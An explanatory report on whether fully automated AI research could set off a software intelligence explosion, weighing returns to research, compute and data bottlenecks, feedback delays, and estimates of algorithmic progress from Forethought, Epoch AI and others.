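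The same unevenness could produce an acceleration that people outside AI research hardly notice. Models might become much better at optimising algorithms, writing code and doing mathematics, where they can test their own answers, while improving more slowly at other work. This could still sustain the loop, which needs only the abilities that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they add that a narrow system might discover a method that helps with everything, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

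### After full automation

People still do much of the research. Writing for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI could do all the research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They call the runaway progress that could result a software intelligence explosion.

In a toy model of the mechanism, all progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Whether progress accelerates depends on how many papers the next doubling takes. In one version of the model, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other it takes only one and a half times as many.

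| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if tripling | Months | Papers needed, if rising by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and progress fizzles out. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and all the doublings together take no more than eight months. The dividing line between the two is reached when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

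In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, full automation makes the last two elasticities multiply to 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Progress then accelerates if and only if the return to research is above 1. Eth and Davidson write this return as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. They can estimate it from the records of human researchers.

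The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated r at about 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve one kind of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson guess that r is now between 1 and 4 when gains in capability are counted as well as gains in efficiency. They lower this range to between 0.5 and 2, which puts 1 well inside it, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips can't keep running more and larger experiments.

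Software could improve quickly for a while even if each doubling took longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would become about 30 times as good in under a year. If r were 3, the second doubling would take 19 days, the third 12 and the fourth less than 8.

### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate the size of such an explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from AI that can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They hold computing power fixed and assume that nobody pauses to check what the systems are doing.

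Their equations have the same form as Jones's, with S for the level of software. Research effort combines cognitive labour, with a weight α (alpha), and computing power for experiments, with a weight of 1 − α. Because the labour comes from AI, it grows in proportion to S, while the computing power stays the same. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(β − λα)

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if λα is greater than β, that is, if r = λα / β is above 1. At their middle values (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25), r is 1.2 and each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last, at least at first.

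They reach 1.2 by adjusting the image-recognition estimate step by step.

| Step | Return to research, r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger machines for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
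| Researchers use up easy ideas before full automation | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are large enough to determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. For instance, if the improvements after the main training contributed nothing, r would be about 0.8 and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60 per cent that r is above 1.

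The jump from 1.4 to 2.8 treats a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs, but more copies don't help with a task that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this kind of substitution implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

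The simulation also requires an estimate of how much progress initially speeds up when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8. In one survey, five researchers put the effect on overall AI progress at between 2 and 20 times. The equations give a speed-up of about 15 times for software, because having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8 times, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. The middle value of 8 is lower partly because earlier AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

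The last input is the distance to the limits of software, where r reaches zero. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person learns a lifetime's knowledge with about 10^24 calculations, and they assume that the first fully automated AI researcher will take 10^28 to train. Matching human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement, give or take a factor of 100. They think software could also improve on the brain by a factor of between 10,000 and 10 billion. For example, the brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in thirty years, whereas a well-known rule for training language models calls for about 20 pieces per adjustable number. Together, these improvements amount to between 6 and 16 years of AI progress at recent rates before software reaches its limit. Davidson and Houlden admit that much of this is guesswork.

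They then ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges.

| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

These probabilities are weaker evidence about self-sustaining acceleration than they seem. In the model, software accounts for half of recent progress and computing power for the other half. With computing power fixed, three years of overall progress therefore requires six years of software progress. If AI made software research eight times as fast, it would produce four years of overall progress in a year without any further acceleration.

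Under the assumed range, the initial speed-up has a 60 per cent chance of exceeding 6 times and a 17 per cent chance of exceeding 20 times. If the pace then stayed constant, those would be the chances of fitting three and ten years of progress into one year. The simulations gave almost the same results, 57 and 18 per cent before rounding. The estimates therefore depend mainly on the initial speed-up, and people's guesses about how much AI speeds up research have been unreliable so far.

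The formula for the jump may also fail for a move from hundreds of researchers to tens of thousands of AI copies, which is far outside anyone's experience. It assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are already. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because researchers can work in parallel only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results. Its author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks past data are less help in predicting it than people assume.

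Davidson and Houlden don't put much faith in their exact figures either. They do think progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast over a year, and might be more than 10 times, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. The conclusion stays about the same in another version of the model, where AI takes over the research gradually and uses up some of the easy ideas on the way.

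### When AI pays for its own chips

All these calculations hold the supply of chips fixed, but owners can spend the money they make from better models on more chips and data. Growth in the chip supply then becomes part of the feedback loop rather than an outside input.

Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add up. If the research loop contributes 0.56, as in their calibration, the economic loops have to contribute another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. By the same formula, if companies spent a fixed share of their income on computing power for training, each extra point on the capabilities index would have to raise that income by about 7 per cent, or by less if they also bought chips for experiments. Nobody has a good estimate of how much an extra point actually raises income. AI companies have spent mostly investors' money so far, so the loop depends on the income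 investors expect from a better model as well as the income it brings in.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the whole economy. In their model, research in one sector can make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation where all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors are automated, output becomes infinite within six years.

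Real output can't become infinite, so this result only means that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it. The simulation also starts with software research fully automated, and whether that will happen is still in doubt. A more useful finding is that small amounts of automation elsewhere can matter, because they let progress in software strengthen progress in other fields. Davidson and colleagues also report that bottlenecks don't change the result if automation spreads quickly enough, but that condition is hard to meet.

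Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain an acceleration on its own at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for the production of more chips. The more likely loops are also slower, since a company can install a new algorithm in a day but takes years to build a chip factory. An economic acceleration could therefore be more likely than a software explosion and still give people much longer to react.

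### How delays limit the pace

A loop also takes time to go round. Researchers have to test a new idea, build it into a model, train the model and put it to work before it can help with the next idea. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, examines the effect of this delay. He uses a reproduction number like the one for epidemics, which counts how many people each patient infects:

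R = χa / σ.

Here R is a ratio, no longer research effort. Its numerator contains a, which is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, and χ (chi), the fraction of that benefit that is left after reviewing, testing and training. The denominator, σ (sigma), measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below. If a is 1.6 times σ but half the benefit is lost because people can't review the agents' work quickly enough, R is only 0.8.

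In this model, the delay does not affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast the gains can grow. A gain can multiply by R at most once per cycle, so if a cycle takes time τ, the growth rate can't exceed ln R / τ, however many researchers or chips a company adds. With R = 1.5, a gain can grow 2.25-fold in a year if each cycle takes six months, or about 11-fold if each takes two months.

Companies could make progress accelerate faster by shortening their training runs. Eth and Davidson note that if algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company can train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to make it better. They conclude that training time would probably delay a software explosion but not prevent it. But using efficiency gains to shorten training leaves less to improve the model, so each cycle would bring a smaller improvement.

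The delay also makes the threshold hard to notice. With R = 1.05 and a six-month cycle, gains grow by at most about 10 per cent a year, which nobody could distinguish from an ordinary good year. A company that hires rapidly and buys many chips can progress very fast even with R well below 1. Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark chart can't show which side of the threshold a company is on. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of AI helps to produce the next, and how much harder the work has become.

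Measuring a single company may miss an acceleration that several companies sustain together. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two companies produces a further gain of 0.7 at the same company and, through published papers, staff who change jobs and shared software, 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone. But if both make a gain of 1, each then gains 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's, for a total of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. This lends some support to McCandlish's argument for keeping the causes of Anthropic's speed-up secret.

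## What could hold back an acceleration driven by software alone?

If AI companies could use only the chips they already own, better software would be their main source of progress. Whether that progress could keep accelerating depends on the elasticities described earlier, which shortages of other inputs could lower. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, computing power and data as possible constraints. Other writers add research judgement and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of agents.

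The longest argument is about experimental compute, the computing power researchers use for trial runs. Even a brilliant automated researcher has to test ideas, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many tests it can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves this problem out and covers only when AI can replace human thinking.

### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

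Economists call two inputs substitutes if having more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A farmer who runs out of weedkiller can hire people to pull up the weeds. A taxi company that runs out of cars gains very little by hiring more drivers.

Adding researchers without adding chips might not speed up AI research much. The researchers might compensate by choosing their experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. But if every good idea eventually needs a large trial run, most of the added researchers would be waiting for chips.

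A common formula for combining two inputs is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where K is experimental compute, L is research labour and R is the resulting research effort. The number ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. At exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(KL).

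The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 10 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 2,550 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the third row as an example. With those values, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That rules out endless acceleration but would still be an enormous speed-up, so it matters a great deal how far below 1 the elasticity is.

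The formula may also fail over such a wide range. In the LessWrong discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one reader points out that computing power for AI experiments has grown about 100 million-fold since AlexNet. The reader argues that someone in a world with far slower machines could have used the same formula to conclude, wrongly, that chips as fast as today's would speed up AI only about fourfold.

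### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices AI companies have made. Computing power has become much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If chips can easily replace people, companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee. The equation is

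ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of computing power. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to that price, compute per employee therefore rises by σ per cent.

One study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, at 2.58. At that value the two are strong substitutes, so a software explosion could happen despite a shortage of chips.

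Leading models keep getting bigger, so researchers may learn less about them each year from a trial run of a given size. Another estimate therefore uses as its input the number of trial runs a company could do at nearly the full size of its leading models, which is research compute divided by training compute. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the paper's model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

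The two answers differ because the price of an experiment can rise while the price of computing falls. If computing power becomes 10 times cheaper but training the leading model takes 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs 10 times as much as before.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They therefore assumed, rather than observed, that the number of near-full-size experiments stayed constant, and they acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

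The first estimate is also sensitive to the data and prices used. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of computing power is adjusted. Whitfill and Wu call the results of all these checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line. By the formula above, that value would cap the speed-up at roughly 300-fold, though a cap that high would hardly be a bottleneck in practice.

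### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Eth and Davidson of Forethought reply that the same chips could run more and more experiments as algorithms improve. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

Suppose a company has enough research chips for four full-size trial runs a year. If a new algorithm is ten times as efficient, the company can run 40 trials of last year's model. But it will probably also use the algorithm to train a better model with the original amount of computing power, and it can still run only four trials of that model a year. Whitfill and Wu note that, for this reason, better algorithms don't increase their count of near-full-size experiments.

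Eth and Davidson's reply is strongest if small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is enough, a company can run a thousand trials with the compute needed for one full-size trial. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, such a fixed advantage doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. It would matter for acceleration only if automated researchers kept getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

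Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm.

### Algorithms that pay off only in large training runs

With a fixed stock of chips, companies couldn't keep making their final training runs larger. Much of the past progress in algorithms may have depended on that growth.

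The threefold yearly gain in efficiency mentioned earlier comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. It amounts to a roughly 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

Researchers took a small language model of modern design, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes they tested, including the move away from an older kind of network, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with other researchers' estimates for untested improvements included, the total reduction was less than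 a factor of 100.

Researchers also compared two designs at several sizes. An LSTM, the older design, reads a text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of most language models, can compare all the pieces directly. The LSTM needed 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending this trend gives a factor of 77 for models of the size common in 2017 and 352 for those of 2023. The transformer's advantage grew more than fourfold in six years because companies were training bigger models.

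| Source of the gain, at 2023 model sizes | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Transformers replace LSTMs | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at any size | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The gains that grow with model size make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs, the total gain since 2012 might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years.

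This affects how much credit researchers should get for past progress. If companies had stopped enlarging their training runs in 2017, researchers could have made the same discoveries and gained far less from them.

The large estimates come from extending a trend far beyond the models tested. The biggest of these had 29 million adjustable numbers, while leading models have many billions. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Their study stops in 2023, so it leaves out the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

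Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study to estimate that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every 7, if computing power had stayed constant. But it adds that the finding could also make an explosion more likely. Larger training runs may make possible improvements that don't work on small models, so a company that automates its research after another large increase in computing power might find many good ideas that nobody has tried.

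Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that halving algorithmic progress could very plausibly block an explosion, because it would also halve the return to research. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for that return already includes a similar reduction, from 3 to 1.7, for the lack of larger machines. Halving the estimate again would count much of the same problem twice.

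### How fast is algorithmic progress?

In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho collected the published estimates for language models. Their central values range from 3 to 20 times a year, and their margins of error extend from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess is now 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though he admits that this guess might change from day to day.

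This uncertainty exists partly because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used. Researchers often compare the training compute of two models with similar ability, which can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If training efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244 million times in a year.

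Raising the estimate of software progress from 3 to 10 times a year makes a software explosion look more likely, because it roughly doubles the estimated return to research. But the usual models attribute all of that progress to research effort and experiments. If much of it came from larger training runs, the models overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. After weighing both corrections, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before looking into the subject. He still puts the chance of software becoming 100,000 times as efficient within a year at about 15 per cent.

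Ho and Parker Whitfill offer a rough calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, total research inputs grew about 3.2-fold. With software improving threefold a year, the return to research is

ln 3 / ln 3.2 ≈ 0.95.

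If the company then stopped adding chips, only labour's third of that return would remain, or about 0.3, in the middle case where σ is 1. Replacing the threefold estimate with Ho's tenfold one raises the result to about 0.7, still below the threshold of 1. Software would have to improve about 30-fold a year to reach the threshold. That is near the top of Ho's range, so an explosion is unlikely but possible by this calculation.

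### Better algorithms or better data?

Ho points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is a more likely reason than larger training runs.

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that, for several years, better training data has produced most of the gains credited to better algorithms. Qwen3, a Chinese model, has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers gave it huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam-style questions that resemble the tests people use to compare models. Companies also pay doctors and scientists to write training examples, and Millidge estimated that two leading suppliers of such data each had revenue of around $1 billion.

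Millidge offered this as an opinion from experience and described his evidence as "just vibes". He suggested checking it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same computing power.

In September 2026, Patel and Han measured how much newer data and newer model designs each improved training efficiency. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they chose a public model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using the newest design and data together made it only about 15 times as efficient, compared with 44 times if the two gains had multiplied.

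This supports Millidge for small models, but careful selection may matter less for large ones, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Patel and Han also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't show. Most of their collections came from the same copy of the web. People can keep filtering it more cleverly, but they will eventually run out of good text to find.

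### Can AI make its own training data?

If better data has driven much of the progress, an acceleration could stall when people can't supply enough of it, though AI could take over much of that work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted in response to Patel and Han's results that automated researchers could test changes to a dataset by training small models on each version. The automated researchers could also write exercises, programs that mark the answers, and simulated workplaces where a model can practise. Ho suggests that such work might even let progress continue without larger training runs.

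Forethought expects improving AI through software to get harder once AI surpasses the best human experts. Until then, developers can collect what experts already know. After that, an AI has to produce training examples better than any it has seen, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. That takes computing power, which would be scarce.

A shortage of training material on new methods could also slow the acceleration. Models learned about transformers from millions of articles, questions and programs written by people. If an AI invented a replacement for the transformer, no such collection would exist, and current models learn poorly from a few documents. The AI would have to write much of the new material itself.

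Forethought argues that these problems would slow an acceleration without stopping it. If successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 9 and 7 months, and the shortage of human data made each take 50 per cent longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months. Each would still be faster than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

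That conclusion depends on the extra thinking staying in proportion. If each improvement in data needed far more thinking than the one before, the later delays would be longer and progress might stop accelerating. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap but has not measured it. It also accepts that a lack of examples of good research could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

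### Is AI good enough at judging research?

Agents did poorly on the most direct test of that ability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

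More encouragingly, Anthropic reported that its model's research decisions beat people's 64 per cent of the time. The two findings can both be right, because a project needs many decisions and one bad choice can ruin it. Suppose that in every 100 decisions, an agent makes the better choice 64 times and a disastrous one 5 times. In a project with 20 decisions, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of avoiding disaster (0.95 to the power of 20).

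Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research, and both models are several months old. But the test does require agents to choose what to try and judge whether the results mean anything. The NanoGPT contests mostly don't require either, because they give agents a score to improve.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes a similar distinction in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects agents to do very well at improving one number, such as a model's error on a fixed test, whereas the best human researchers combine many ideas to improve a model in several ways at once. He thinks over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He remembers similar excitement about software for designing neural networks automatically from his time as a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but the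 software never changed his job.

A reader of an earlier Interconnects essay replied that people who forecast a fast acceleration are imagining AI that beats humans at research as a whole, not only at writing code. Lambert's examples are better evidence about when such AI might arrive than about what would follow if it did.

### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert accepts that AI already helps improve AI, but he expects friction to waste more and more of the gain. He calls this lossy self-improvement and thinks progress will look more linear than exponential.

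His main example is the number of agents that one person can direct. A researcher can easily use three or four. Some could find useful work for 30 or 40 a day, but hardly anyone could think of 300 good tasks. With 300 tasks in an eight-hour day, a researcher would have 96 seconds to plan each one and check the result.

AI supervisors could remove this limit if their judgement were good enough. Lambert's other reason, that copies of the same model tend to produce similar solutions, would still apply. The growth models in the previous section account for this duplication with the exponent λ, but nobody has measured it for thousands of agents.

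Lambert also expects people to keep arguing over who gets the chips. He doubts that any company would hand billions of dollars' worth of computing power to AI systems to use as they like. He considers this a minor obstacle, and companies can change their minds quickly, as OpenAI did with its coding agents.

An older idea, the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, underlies these frictions. According to a summary that Lambert quotes, Allen argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, according to the same summary.

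Patents are a poor measure of progress, since one patent can cover a trivial gadget or the transistor. Allen's point about understanding also matters less if people can build AI without understanding intelligence, as they largely have with neural networks. The β in the growth equation already represents the rest of his argument, that each discovery makes the next one harder. Whether this brake prevents acceleration depends on its strength, which has to be measured.

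### Which experiments could settle the compute question?

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from old records and should run experiments instead. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing how much each improves its software. They also propose testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much of past progress came from data, as Patel and Han have since begun to do.

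One reader doubted that such experiments would add much to existing research and preferred to study which research tasks AI still can't do, and why. Ho and Whitfill don't claim the experiments would settle everything either. Only a few companies have enough chips to test an idea at the size of a leading model, and a short trial can't show how well researchers would adapt to a shortage lasting years.

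The formula at the beginning of this section gives an idea of what randomly assigned computing budgets could reveal. Teams given only a tenth of the usual computing power should produce 43 per cent as much as the others if σ is 2, and 18 per cent if σ is 0.5. A reasonably large experiment could probably detect that difference. It would be much harder to tell a σ of 1 from a σ of 0.83, because the figures are then 32 and 28 per cent. Yet extra labour can speed up research without limit if σ is 1, but at most 32-fold if σ is 0.83.
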